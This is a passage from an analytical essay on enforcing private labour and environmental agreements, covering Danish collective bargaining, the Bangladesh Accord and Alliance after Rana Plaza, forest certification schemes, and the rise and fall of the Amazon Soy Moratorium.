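The unions' strongest weapon in such a conflict is sympathy action, in which workers with no dispute of their own stop serving the company that refuses to sign, for example by refusing to deliver its goods or handle its waste. The peace obligation allows this as long as the main dispute is lawful and the unions give proper notice. As Knudsen and colleagues explain, a union doesn't have to ballot the company's employees or have most of them as members. Sympathy action can therefore work even where hardly anyone in the company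 belongs to a union.

Foreign companies have continued to challenge sympathy action. In May 2026 the Labour Court upheld its use against a Lithuanian builder that objected to paying a housing allowance of 25 kroner an hour to workers who did not live in Denmark when they were hired. The company argued that the allowance discriminated against foreign firms. Gheysen and Madsen (2026) report in *The Labour Court* that the court found no such discrimination and gave weight to the aim of preventing social dumping.

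In 2015 the airline Ryanair refused to negotiate an agreement for pilots and cabin crew based in Denmark. *Ryanair's Encounter with the Danish Labour Market Model* (2015), by the law firm Plesner, follows the case through the Labour Court, which ruled that the union could lawfully take action to obtain an agreement. The union's first notice failed because it didn't list the members involved, and the planned sympathy action failed with it. The union sent a second notice, due to take effect on the night of July 17. Ryanair then avoided an agreement by closing its bases in Copenhagen and Billund, an option McDonald's did not have.

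The ruling had depended largely on where the crews were based. In two earlier cases, about international rail and road transport, the court had rejected unions' right to act because the work in Denmark was only a minor part of a journey between countries. Closing the bases therefore removed the main connection to Denmark that supported the union's claim. McDonald's had no similar option, because it needed employees in Denmark to sell food there.

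A counterparty can't impose terms that would cost a company more than leaving would. In the Ryanair dispute, the union had the law on its side and could disrupt the airline's operations, but it could not make Ryanair keep its Danish jobs.

### What the state contributes

Unions and employers depend on the state to enforce their rules. The Labour Court Act gives the Labour Court exclusive authority over breaches of collective agreements, and creditors can enforce its judgments like those of any civil court. The Ministry of Employment pays most of the court's costs. The official conciliator, another public office, can postpone a strike while the parties negotiate and can draft a compromise that they must put to a ballot.

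The state has also helped unions recruit. In 1907 Denmark introduced the Ghent system, under which workers insure themselves against unemployment through funds that unions set up. After the Second World War the state paid a growing share of the cost. Workers could join a fund without joining the union, but many joined both. The funds gave workers a personal reason to belong to a union, the kind of incentive Olson thought a large group needed.

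Later governments weakened the link between unions and unemployment insurance funds. From the early 1980s they made the insurance less attractive, and in 2002 a conservative-liberal government allowed funds that recruit across all occupations. In 2006 Denmark outlawed the closed shop, in which an employer hires only members of a particular union. The unions that had relied most on their funds for recruitment lost members.

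Danish unions survived a national lockout and reached the September Compromise before Denmark had the Ghent system or a proper Labour Court. But public money and public courts have since helped keep them strong. Denmark is therefore good evidence of what an organized counterparty can do, but weaker evidence that one could last this long without state support.

The state can also override collective bargaining. In 2013 the association of municipalities, backed by the government, locked out some 43,000 teachers for 25 days in a dispute over working time. When the union refused to give in, Parliament ended the conflict with a law that removed the existing working-time agreement, as the employers had wanted. The two sides did not reach a new national agreement until 2020.

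In 2021 the government imposed terms on nurses after thousands had lawfully struck over pay. Nurses at several hospitals then walked out in protest, usually for a symbolic hour. These walkouts were unlawful because the imposed terms had restored the peace obligation. The Local's *Danish nurses told by court to return to work* reported that the Labour Court ordered the nurses back and that they could face fines of 56 kroner an hour.

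In both cases the employer was part of the public sector, and politicians could decide the outcome. A public sector union can enforce a current agreement, but it can strike over the next one only as long as Parliament tolerates the disruption.

### Fewer members behind the agreements

Danish unions still have far more members than unions in most countries, but the unions that negotiate and enforce agreements have lost ground. The figures below come from Ibsen and Arnholtz's *Organisationsgrad på det danske arbejdsmarked* (2026) and Danmarks Statistik's official membership count, *Lønmodtagerorganisationernes medlemstal* (2026).

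| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in any union | 73.1% (2011) | 68% |
| Employees in unions under the three main confederations | 61.7% (2008) | 51.9% |
| Members of unions in the largest confederation, FH | 1.34 million (2007) | 1.04 million |
| Members of unions outside the confederations | 249,000 (2007) | 470,000 |

Total union membership reached a record of nearly 2 million in 2025, but the number of employees has grown faster since 2007. Some of FH's losses reflect a shift from manual work to jobs that require a degree, since the confederation for graduates gained about 181,000 members over the same period.

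Growth outside the confederations is more troubling for the system. Much of it is in "yellow" unions, which offer legal help and advice but generally don't strike and rarely sign agreements. They can charge less than €10 a month, while traditional unions typically charge €60 to €70. Det Faglige Hus, the largest, had just over 207,000 members in 2025, more than 3F, although it consists of three separate organizations.

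Members of these unions often benefit from agreements that other unions negotiated. In a 2025 survey reported in *Kollektiv overenskomstdækning i Danmark* (Høgedahl and Esbjerg, 2025), 58% of them said that a collective agreement covered their job, as did half of the workers who belonged to no union. An employer that has signed an agreement must apply it to everyone in the relevant jobs, so a worker can receive the agreed pay without paying fees to the union that negotiated it. Traditional unions regard this as free riding. Losing fee income and potential strikers could eventually make it harder for them to win agreements, though they still bring hundreds of cases a year.

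The agreements' requirements have also changed. Knudsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the workforce has an agreement that sets no pay figure, leaving pay to the workplace, and about 60% has one that sets only a minimum. High compliance on pay may therefore mean less than it once did. But unions have won pensions, training and parental leave, so the agreements now require more in other respects.

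Digital platforms, such as apps that match customers with couriers or cleaners, make it harder for both unions and employers' associations to recruit members. *Denmark* (2020), by FAOS, a research center at the University of Copenhagen, explains that platform companies often use self-employed workers instead of employees. These companies have small wage bills and little reason to join an employers' association, and their workers are hard for unions to organize. At the time, self-employed people without staff made up 5% of the Danish workforce, and part-timers with very few hours made up another 10%.

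Denmark now loses few working days to labour conflict. Danmarks Statistik counted 4,700 in 2025, compared with 243,400 in 2021, when nurses went on strike. The low number could mean that the two sides know each other's strength and settle, or that unions have become less willing to fight. Real wages rose in nearly every year from 2000 to 2019, which is evidence against the second explanation, at least for that period.

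Danish unions, employers and politicians have united in opposition to the European Union's minimum wage directive. Many of them see European rules on pay as an attack on a system that works because legislators stay out of it. The directive requires countries where collective agreements cover less than 80% of workers to draw up a plan for raising coverage, but it doesn't require Denmark to introduce a statutory minimum wage.

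Denmark may fall on either side of that line because estimates of its agreement coverage differ. Høgedahl and Esbjerg report that the employers' confederation put coverage at 82% in 2023, whereas only 69% of workers in their own survey said an agreement covered them. Both figures are uncertain because the confederation has to estimate coverage among nonmember companies, and many workers don't know whether they have an agreement. Coverage is nearly complete in public administration but only about 47% in hotels and restaurants, the industry in which McDonald's signed.

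Denmark asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the directive. In November 2025 the court upheld most of it, including the 80% threshold. The court struck down two provisions on how countries set and adjust statutory minimum wages, but this made little difference to Denmark because it has no statutory minimum wage.

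## Did clothing brands keep a binding deal with unions better than their own code?

Danish unions have a public court and more than a million members to help them enforce their agreements. Garment workers in Bangladesh had nothing comparable in 2013, when collective bargaining was almost unknown in their industry and the state enforced its safety laws weakly. The European and North American brands that bought the clothes relied mainly on their own codes of conduct for suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance.

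On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed about five clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023) reports that auditors had examined two of those factories against the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an audit program of the Brussels organization amfori. Five months before the collapse, a fire at another garment factory had killed 112 workers.

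### The Accord and the Alliance

Before the Rana Plaza collapse, labor groups had wanted brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Gap helped shape the text in 2011 but would not sign it, and in October 2012 it announced its own program, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labor rights groups. After the collapse, brands came under intense pressure to act together, and in May 2013 a group of them signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with IndustriALL and UNI, two global union federations based in Switzerland.

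By July some seventy brands, mostly European, supported the Accord. That month seventeen American clothing companies announced a separate plan, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (*Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?*, The Regulatory Review, 2013). The Alliance later had 29 members, including Walmart, Gap and Target. According to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2022), the American retailers refused to sign the Accord because unions were part of it and because it included a binding arbitration clause.

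The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* set up similar programs of inspection, repair and training. They differ mainly in who could enforce a brand's commitments.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A committee with equal union and company seats, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | The member companies and their board |
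| Who could act against a brand | The unions, through binding arbitration | The Alliance itself, under its bylaws |
| Who inspected factories | Staff under an independent chief inspector | Inspectors that each brand chose from an approved list |
| What it published | Each factory's inspection report and repair plan | A monthly list of factories, problems and progress |
| Highest annual fee for a brand | $500,000 | $1 million |
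| Who paid for repairs | Factories, but brands had to agree terms that made repairs affordable | Factories, with loans from brands that chose to offer them |
| Workers covered | About 2.5 million | About 1.2 million |
| First term | Five years from May 2013 | About five and a half years, from mid-2013 to December 2018 |

The Alliance covered between 600 and 700 factories. New York University's Stern School of Business (2017) counted 2,256 factories and 3.2 million workers across the two programs. The programs' separate totals add up to 3.7 million workers, so roughly half a million probably worked in factories that belonged to both.

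The Alliance bound its members more tightly than most unilateral codes do. A company that left within two years owed all five years' fees, less what it had already paid. The largest members paid two years' fees, or $2 million, at the start, so leaving in the first year would have cost each another $3 million. This partly addresses Lenox's concern that a firm can escape punishment by leaving a scheme, though a company that stopped buying from Bangladesh could leave for much less.

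Nobody outside the Alliance could enforce any of its other promises. The agreement gave no rights to third parties, and members waived all claims against one another. Two-thirds of the members could amend it at any time, so once there were 29 members, 20 could have dropped any requirement, but they used this power to make the code stricter. *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) required factories to let workers refuse work that put their lives in imminent danger. The Accord had given workers a broader right from the start, letting them refuse work if they had reasonable grounds to think the building unsafe.

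### Taking a brand to The Hague

In both programs, factories that would not make repairs received warnings and then lost their orders. The Alliance suspended 179 factories from the supply chains of all its members. A 2025 brief from the International Growth Centre, a development research network, concludes that the repairs succeeded largely because buyers in both programs threatened to end orders. Factory owners therefore faced an organized counterparty, the brands, in both programs.

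The programs differed in what a brand risked if it neglected its own duties. Under the Accord, a union could take a complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

IndustriALL and UNI used this procedure against two brands in July and October 2016. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers repair hazards on time or ensured that the suppliers could afford the work. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, and planned a hearing for March 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). According to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm, one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their second round of arguments.

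IndustriALL announced that the second brand had agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union-run fund for supply-chain workers. The unions did not disclose the first brand's payment. *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (UNI Global Union, July 2018) put the total from both brands at more than $2.3 million.

The only arbitration cases from the Accord's first five years show that the unions could make a brand pay. But $2 million spread over 150 factories is only about $13,000 each. The tribunal kept both brands' names secret, so neither suffered much damage to its reputation. The unions relied on lawyers who worked for free, and took about eighteen months to get a settlement. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable.

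Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, report that factories paid for most of the repairs under both programs while buyers pressed them for lower prices. The Accord required more of brands than the Alliance did mainly through its financing clause, which seems to have been the hardest part to enforce.

### Which program repaired faster?

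The Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) argues that a safety program in Bangladesh can be effective only if worker representatives can enforce it and help run it. In defense of its program, the Alliance said in its final report in November 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of repairs, including 90% of those most critical to life, and that 428 factories had finished everything in their original repair plans (The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018)). About two years earlier, 63% of repairs were complete, according to The Daily Star's *63pc repair works complete in Alliance factories*.

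The Clean Clothes Campaign reported in *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* that the Accord's factories had completed 84% of their repairs by April 2018. When the Accord entered its final year, more than 400 factories had done over 90% of the work but only 65 had finished, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The Alliance's figure is higher, but it dates from seven months later and covers far fewer factories. Dropping slow factories also raises the average. If the Alliance had 600 factories left at 93%, and the 179 it suspended had done half their repairs, the average for all 779 would be about 83%. The Accord's 84% also leaves out factories it no longer covered, so a fair comparison would adjust both figures. Both programs measured their own progress, although the Accord's published inspection reports made its claims easier to check.

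The Alliance, a code that brands wrote for themselves, got most of the repairs done in several hundred factories, at about the same pace as a binding agreement. The figures do not show that it was faster, but they are strong evidence that it could work.

The Alliance did worse on its promise to set up safety committees of workers and managers. It began in April 2016 and expected most of its factories to have a working committee by July 2018. Its final report counted 181, according to the news agency UNB, which is less than a third of its factories. No union could bring a complaint about the shortfall. The Accord involved unions but was also slow. At the start of its last year, it was still training a little over 300 committees and covered at least 1,500 factories.

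The Alliance's record also can't show what a code would achieve in an industry with no organized counterparty, because its members shared factories and coordinated inspections with the Accord. An Alliance factory that also supplied Accord brands had to satisfy the Accord's inspectors, and poor performance by the Alliance would have strengthened the case for the unions' plan.

Brands also chose which program to join, so the Accord may have attracted companies that would have behaved well anyway. A brand that expected to meet the Accord's demands easily had less reason to fear arbitration. Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify the importers that could have joined either program, and studied which of them did.

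Rana Plaza also drew exceptional attention. Western governments withdrew trade benefits from Bangladesh, and its parliament strengthened the labor law within three months. Brands had strong reasons to be seen making repairs, whatever they had signed. Each program was near the end of its first term before it had to get brands to pay for safety once the public had lost interest.

### Safety, wages and jobs

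The best evidence about a single program comes from Boudreau's experiment with the Alliance. Bangladeshi law had required safety committees since 2013, but few factories complied. In 2017 and 2018 the Alliance trained committee members and closely monitored the committees for six months in 41 randomly chosen factories, while 43 others waited. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people.

Compliance with the law rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the monitored factories, and an index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.14. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs. Nearly all the improvement came in well-managed factories, and after ten months the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block it.

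The experiment shows that private buyers can enforce a rule the state neglects, even without a union's support. It does not compare the Alliance with the Accord, and the committees it studied cost far less than a new staircase or a stronger column.

Industry-wide estimates of how workers fared after Rana Plaza differ, and depend heavily on the comparison group. In their 2020 draft, Bossavie and colleagues compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but women's wages, after an initial rise, had fallen by at least 20% by 2016. The published version, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), compared garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. In that comparison, conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and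 wages were about 10% higher.

Both estimates include the effect of a higher minimum wage for garment workers, which the government introduced in December 2013, so neither the gains nor any losses can be attributed entirely to the brands' programs.

The most critical estimate comes from Grier, Mahmood and Powell's *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (2023), which compared Bangladesh with a weighted average of other countries. It concluded that the response to the Rana Plaza disaster led to 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. Employment didn't noticeably drop after the disaster, so the estimate means that the industry grew much less than the comparison suggests it would have. The industry had grown by about 15% a year since the early 1980s, and some slowdown was likely in any case.

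Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, surveyed 179 firms in the Accord or the Alliance and 143 firms in neither. Labor productivity rose more in the participating firms, but profits and access to markets did not. If safety doesn't raise profits, factory owners have little reason to maintain it once buyers stop requiring it.

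None of these studies can show whether the Accord did better than the Alliance. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics surveyed 152 managers and 1,500 workers, but could not separate the effects of the two programs because so many factories belonged to both.

Factory deaths fell. A spokeswoman for the Clean Clothes Campaign told Devex, in *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, that factory fires had killed 414 workers between 2006 and 2009, and that safety failures had killed about 40 in the five years after Rana Plaza. Both programs probably deserve some credit, and together they covered well over half of the industry. Neither covered subcontractors that brands did not list as suppliers.

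### After the first five years

The programs differed most clearly when their first terms ended. The Alliance, which its members had set up for a limited term, closed on December 31, 2018. Of its 29 members, 22 joined Nirapon, a new organization with similar safety functions that was still operating in mid-2022. The other seven had made no commitment to join.

The unions and brands replaced the Accord with a new agreement in 2018, and again in 2021 and 2023. Signing remained voluntary. IndustriALL complained in 2018 that brands that stayed out were getting a free ride, since a factory that is safe for one customer is safe for all of them. But the number of signatories has grown. The 2021 agreement became the International Accord, which the parties extended to Pakistan in 2023. By September 2026 it had 300 signatories, the most ever, according to *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International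 Accord* (Lawler, 2026).

Signing may also have become cheaper. Under the current *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), a brand pays at most $250,000 a year, half the original limit, and Bangladeshi manufacturers cover 50% of the inspection program's running costs. Brands must still make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refuse them.

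The unions have lost some control over inspections. Since 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, has run them. Unions, brands and factory owners have equal numbers of seats on its board, and decisions need the consent of all three, so owners can block decisions about inspections of their own factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* criticizes the power owners have gained, sometimes with the support of international brands. The unions and brands can withdraw their support from the council through the International Accord's steering committee, but they would then have to find another way to inspect the factories.

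On repairs, the binding deal has no proven advantage over the brands' own code, but it has lasted longer and still gives unions a way to act against a brand. Brands' duties under the Bangladesh agreement end on December 31, 2026, unless the brands and unions renew it.

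## Do schemes agreed with campaign groups hold better than industry's own?

The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could take a brand to arbitration. Environmental groups rarely have a contract to enforce, and they have no members among a company's employees who could strike. They mainly put pressure on a company through its customers. In forestry and farming, campaigners have won a say this way over where timber and crops come from, and timber companies have responded with schemes of their own.

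### How a timber label works

Environmental groups, social groups and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its standard for forest management covers matters such as wildlife, workers' safety and the rights of local people. A landowner who wants to use the FSC label hires a certifier, an auditing company that the scheme has approved. The auditors read the management plan, visit the forest and talk to workers and neighbors. If the forest passes, the owner receives a five-year certificate, and the auditors normally return every year.

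When auditors find a serious failure, the owner has about three months to correct it. If the owner doesn't, the certifier suspends the certificate and the owner can't sell timber under the label. Suspension hurts the owner only if buyers care about the label, so the scheme depends on retailers and paper companies that ask for it.

A campaign group can join the FSC and vote. Members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the votes however many members it has. Timber companies therefore can't take control by joining in large numbers.

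Outsiders can also complain to the certifier and then to the body that approves certifiers. For the worst conduct, the FSC can cut ties with a whole corporate group. In 2011 Greenpeace complained about the timber group Danzer, after security forces in the Democratic Republic of Congo attacked villagers in dispute with a Danzer subsidiary. The FSC expelled Danzer in 2013 and readmitted it the following year. Greenpeace acted much as a counterparty would, but it had to persuade the FSC to impose the sanction, which took two years.

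Campaign groups can leave a scheme when they lose an argument within it. Greenpeace International, a founding member of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), let its membership lapse in 2018, objecting that the FSC applied its rules unevenly and that its label could not guarantee forest protection in countries with weak law enforcement. The FSC continued without it. A group's departure harms a scheme only if buyers leave too, and the group gives up its vote.

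The industry's rival schemes initially gave their critics no such role. The American forest and paper trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes, in 1999. Both now use outside auditors. The American scheme has a board with environmental, social and economic sections, but the campaign group ForestEthics dismissed it as greenwash. Conservation groups that sit on such a board may only be the industry's partners.

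No company can change the rules of the FSC alone, but the FSC's members can vote to loosen them. The FSC long refused to certify most plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. In 2022 its members voted to admit plantations that replaced forest before the end of 2020, if the owners make up for the damage.

### Three promises in Chile

The best comparison of the different kinds of scheme comes from Chile, where timber companies were cutting down natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, studied three schemes that banned the practice.

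Chile's main forestry trade association and several government-linked agencies developed the CERTFOR certification scheme when American retailers began asking for sustainable timber. PEFC later endorsed it. The two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, chose CERTFOR for most of their subsidiaries, while some other companies chose FSC certification.

The third scheme grew out of a dispute between environmental groups and Chilean forestry companies. In September 2002 ForestEthics placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that urged Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it carried the FSC label. Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, helped bring the two sides together. In 2003 Arauco, CMPC, Home Depot and ten environmental groups signed the Joint Solutions Project. The companies promised not to clear natural forest on their land or encourage other owners to do so, and in return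 the groups would end the bad publicity. A third company reached a similar agreement in 2007, by which time the participants owned 64% of Chile's plantations.

The Joint Solutions Project was a negotiated agreement, and the campaigners could punish a breach by going back to the newspapers and Home Depot, whereas CERTFOR's critics could only complain from outside the scheme.

Heilmayr and Lambin used land-use maps to measure how fast each company-owned property converted natural forest to plantation from 1986 to 2001 and from 2001 to 2011. They matched properties in one of the three schemes with similar properties in none of them, and compared how much the rate changed in each group. The average property converted 2.35% of its natural forest a year in the first period.

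| Scheme, on its own | What campaign groups could do | Change in yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | Vote, complain or leave | Down 0.87 percentage points (± 0.37) |
| Joint Solutions Project | Resume the campaign | Down 0.51 points (± 0.30) |
| CERTFOR | Criticize from outside | No significant reduction |

The FSC's advantage over CERTFOR held up in the main alternative analyses, but its advantage over the Joint Solutions Project was less secure. All three schemes made broadly the same promise about clearing forest, so a weaker ban is unlikely to explain CERTFOR's result. The rules did differ slightly, since only the FSC penalized owners for forest they had already replaced.

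Heilmayr and Lambin conclude that collaboration between companies and campaigners works better than confrontation. They say that three schemes are too few to prove it, and the companies' histories also complicate the comparison. Early FSC members had been converting forest more slowly than the other companies before they joined, and they were willing to work with environmental groups, so the FSC estimate may partly reflect the kind of company that volunteers for a strict scheme. Campaigners chose companies for the Joint Solutions Project because those companies had been clearing forest quickly. The project's smaller estimate is therefore arguably better evidence that outsiders changed a company's behavior, although a company that clears a lot of forest also has more room to improve.

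Confrontation also seems to have strengthened the collaborative schemes. Early reviews of CERTFOR found weak protection for natural forests, and the final standard was clearer, perhaps because it had to compete with the FSC. Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, but later sought FSC certificates after campaigners kept up their criticism.

None of the schemes stopped the clearing. Taken together, they cut the conversion rate by between 2% and 23%, but this result was not statistically significant when Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for similarities among properties of the same company. They estimate that the schemes saved 3,820 hectares, while the properties in the study lost 124,000 hectares over the whole 25 years. Some of the clearing after 2001 took place before companies had made any promise, so the study probably understates compliance.

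### The same label in other countries

The FSC has done less well in Mexico. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) used a similar method to compare certified forests with matched uncertified ones, before and after certification, and could not detect any effect on deforestation. That doesn't prove that the effect was zero. But if most forests that earn a certificate were already well run, certification rewards their owners without changing how other forests are managed. In Indonesia, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) found that FSC certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008.

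Palm oil certification shows that a scheme can change what its members do but have little effect on the wider problem. Growers, traders, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups jointly run the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, but environmental and social groups hold only four of the 16 seats on its board. Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, followed about 188,000 square kilometers of plantations from 2001 to 2015. Certification cut the yearly rate of forest loss by a third, from an expected 9.8% to 6.6%. It made no difference to fires or to forest loss on peatland, the most carbon-rich soil.

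Most certified plantations had little forest left when they joined. In 2015 they held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesian palm oil plantations. Downs and colleagues' warning about treaties fits this case well, because growers could most easily promise to protect forest where the least of it remained. In 2018 the Roundtable responded to critics of its standard by adopting a stricter rule against clearing forest.

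### Who pays the auditor

In nearly all these schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses the certifier and pays its fee. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient rival.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much the way auditors are paid matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment shows that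 the way auditors are paid can change what they report and, in turn, what companies do, though timber auditors may be more scrupulous than Gujarat's were, since a label with a bad name is worth less to all its users.

To address this problem, the FSC has a separate body, Assurance Services International, which accredits the certifiers, accompanies some audits and can suspend a certifier that does poor work. This makes leniency riskier for certifiers, but the forest owner still chooses which one to hire.

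The broadest criticism came in 2020 from MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that had spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, which companies and outside groups govern together. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, it reviewed 40 of them and concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or getting them a remedy. One main reason it gave was that the people at risk, such as plantation workers or villagers, rarely had real power in the schemes. Professional campaign groups usually spoke for them, if anyone did.

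MSI Integrity still valued the schemes as places to learn and build trust. The schemes' defenders argue that labels were never meant to replace the law, and that they reach forests where the law barely operates. Evidence from Chile gives this defense some support. The country's parliament took 15 years to pass a native forest law, while the schemes worked on properties that had been losing forest more than twice as fast as central Chile as a whole.

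### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium, which used no labels or certificates, put much more pressure on producers. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign brought threats of boycotts, the companies that trade Brazilian soybeans agreed not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after a cutoff date, which later became July 2008.

Traders, Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil sat together on the Soy Working Group. Analysts compared satellite images of deforestation with images of soy fields. When soy appeared on land cleared after the cutoff, the traders stopped buying from that property. The ban covered the whole farm, so an owner couldn't sell the traders soy from old fields and send the rest elsewhere. The traders in the agreement bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, which left a banned farmer few other customers.

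The agreement held because traders could refuse a farmer's crop and campaigners could damage a trader's reputation with its customers abroad. Greenpeace and WWF met all four tests of a counterparty: they had a stake in the forest, could detect breaches by satellite, could organize a boycott and could decide when to call one. The farmers, however, were not parties to the agreement.

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the agreement's record. Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon came directly from forest. Afterwards almost none did, even though the area under soy more than tripled, because farmers expanded onto land that others had cleared long before. In its first ten years the moratorium cut deforestation by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, in areas at risk from soy, which implies that about 3.3 million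 hectares were still cleared there.

The government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, and some of the pressure may have moved to the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest. The 35% estimate is meant to separate the moratorium's effect from that of other policies, unlike Greenpeace's figure of a 69% fall in the monitored municipalities between 2009 and 2022. Rausch and colleagues had funding from WWF-Switzerland, and Reis works for WWF-Brazil, one of the moratorium's defenders in court. Soy growers cited a study by a Brazilian competition institute that found no reduction in deforestation, but specialists told Repórter Brasil (2026) that its method was flawed.

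Even allowing generously for these doubts, the moratorium did better than any certification scheme discussed here. It also lasted, as the parties renewed it for short periods at first and agreed in 2016 to continue it indefinitely, until public protection of the forest was good enough.

### How Brazil's states undid it

Brazilian law lets a landowner in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property. The moratorium made no exception for legal clearing, so a farmer could obey the law and still lose most buyers. Growers and their political allies called this a foreign restriction on Brazilian land and attacked it through competition law and taxes.

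In August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium within ten days or face heavy fines (Mano, 2025, *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters*). It was investigating whether traders that jointly refused to buy from certain farms were acting as a cartel. A week later a federal judge overturned the order as "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP. At the end of September CADE voted to let the moratorium run until the end of the year.

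King and Lenox had warned that competition law limits how far companies can punish each other. Here it also threatened their power to punish suppliers. The moratorium worked because nearly every buyer applied the same rule to the same farms, but this also made it look like a cartel. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it. If the traders were a cartel, they don't seem to have pushed prices down.

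The tax law in Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, did more damage. It denied tax breaks and access to public land to companies whose environmental rules went beyond the legal minimum. The Supreme Court allowed the state to withdraw the tax breaks, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. By July, four states had such laws and two more were considering them, as Bouças (2026) reports in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*.

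The traders left the Amazon soy moratorium before they lost any money. On December 25, 2025, their association, ABIOVE, gave notice that it was withdrawing, which required only about 30 days, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Its members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO. Two other large traders, Amaggi and Glencore, also left. ABIOVE said that individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks. In July 2026, the moratorium's website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

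Suppose that refusing soy from cleared land costs a trader $10 million a year and a boycott would cost it $30 million, so the trader stays in the agreement. If a state then withdraws $50 million in tax breaks from every company that stays, leaving saves the trader $60 million, twice what the boycott would cost. The trader has a reason to leave, even though the campaigners are as well organized as before.

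Leaving together was probably also safer for the traders. While most of them were in the moratorium, a European buyer could have punished one that quit by buying from another. Once they had all left, the buyer would have had to find soy from outside the Amazon or accept what the traders offered.

Growers had little to gain from ending the moratorium. Rausch and colleagues calculate that its end opens up about 739,000 hectares that owners had cleared legally since 2008 and that are suitable for soy, mostly on properties that don't grow it. Farmers already had enough eligible land on their own farms to expand soy by nearly 20%. They suspect that much of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit from clearing and selling land on the frontier. The opponents were concentrated in a few states where soy is a major industry, and state legislators listened to them. Olson would have expected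 such a concentrated group to organize well.

### A legal agreement without members

On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered an end to the court cases and administrative proceedings against it. CADE closed its investigation later that month. But the court also upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that withhold tax breaks and land from companies that join such agreements. Justice Flávio Dino, whose opinion prevailed, reasoned that companies may choose whom they buy soy from and states may choose whom they subsidize (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*). The court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed about the subsidies, arguing that governments should not use taxes to penalize companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

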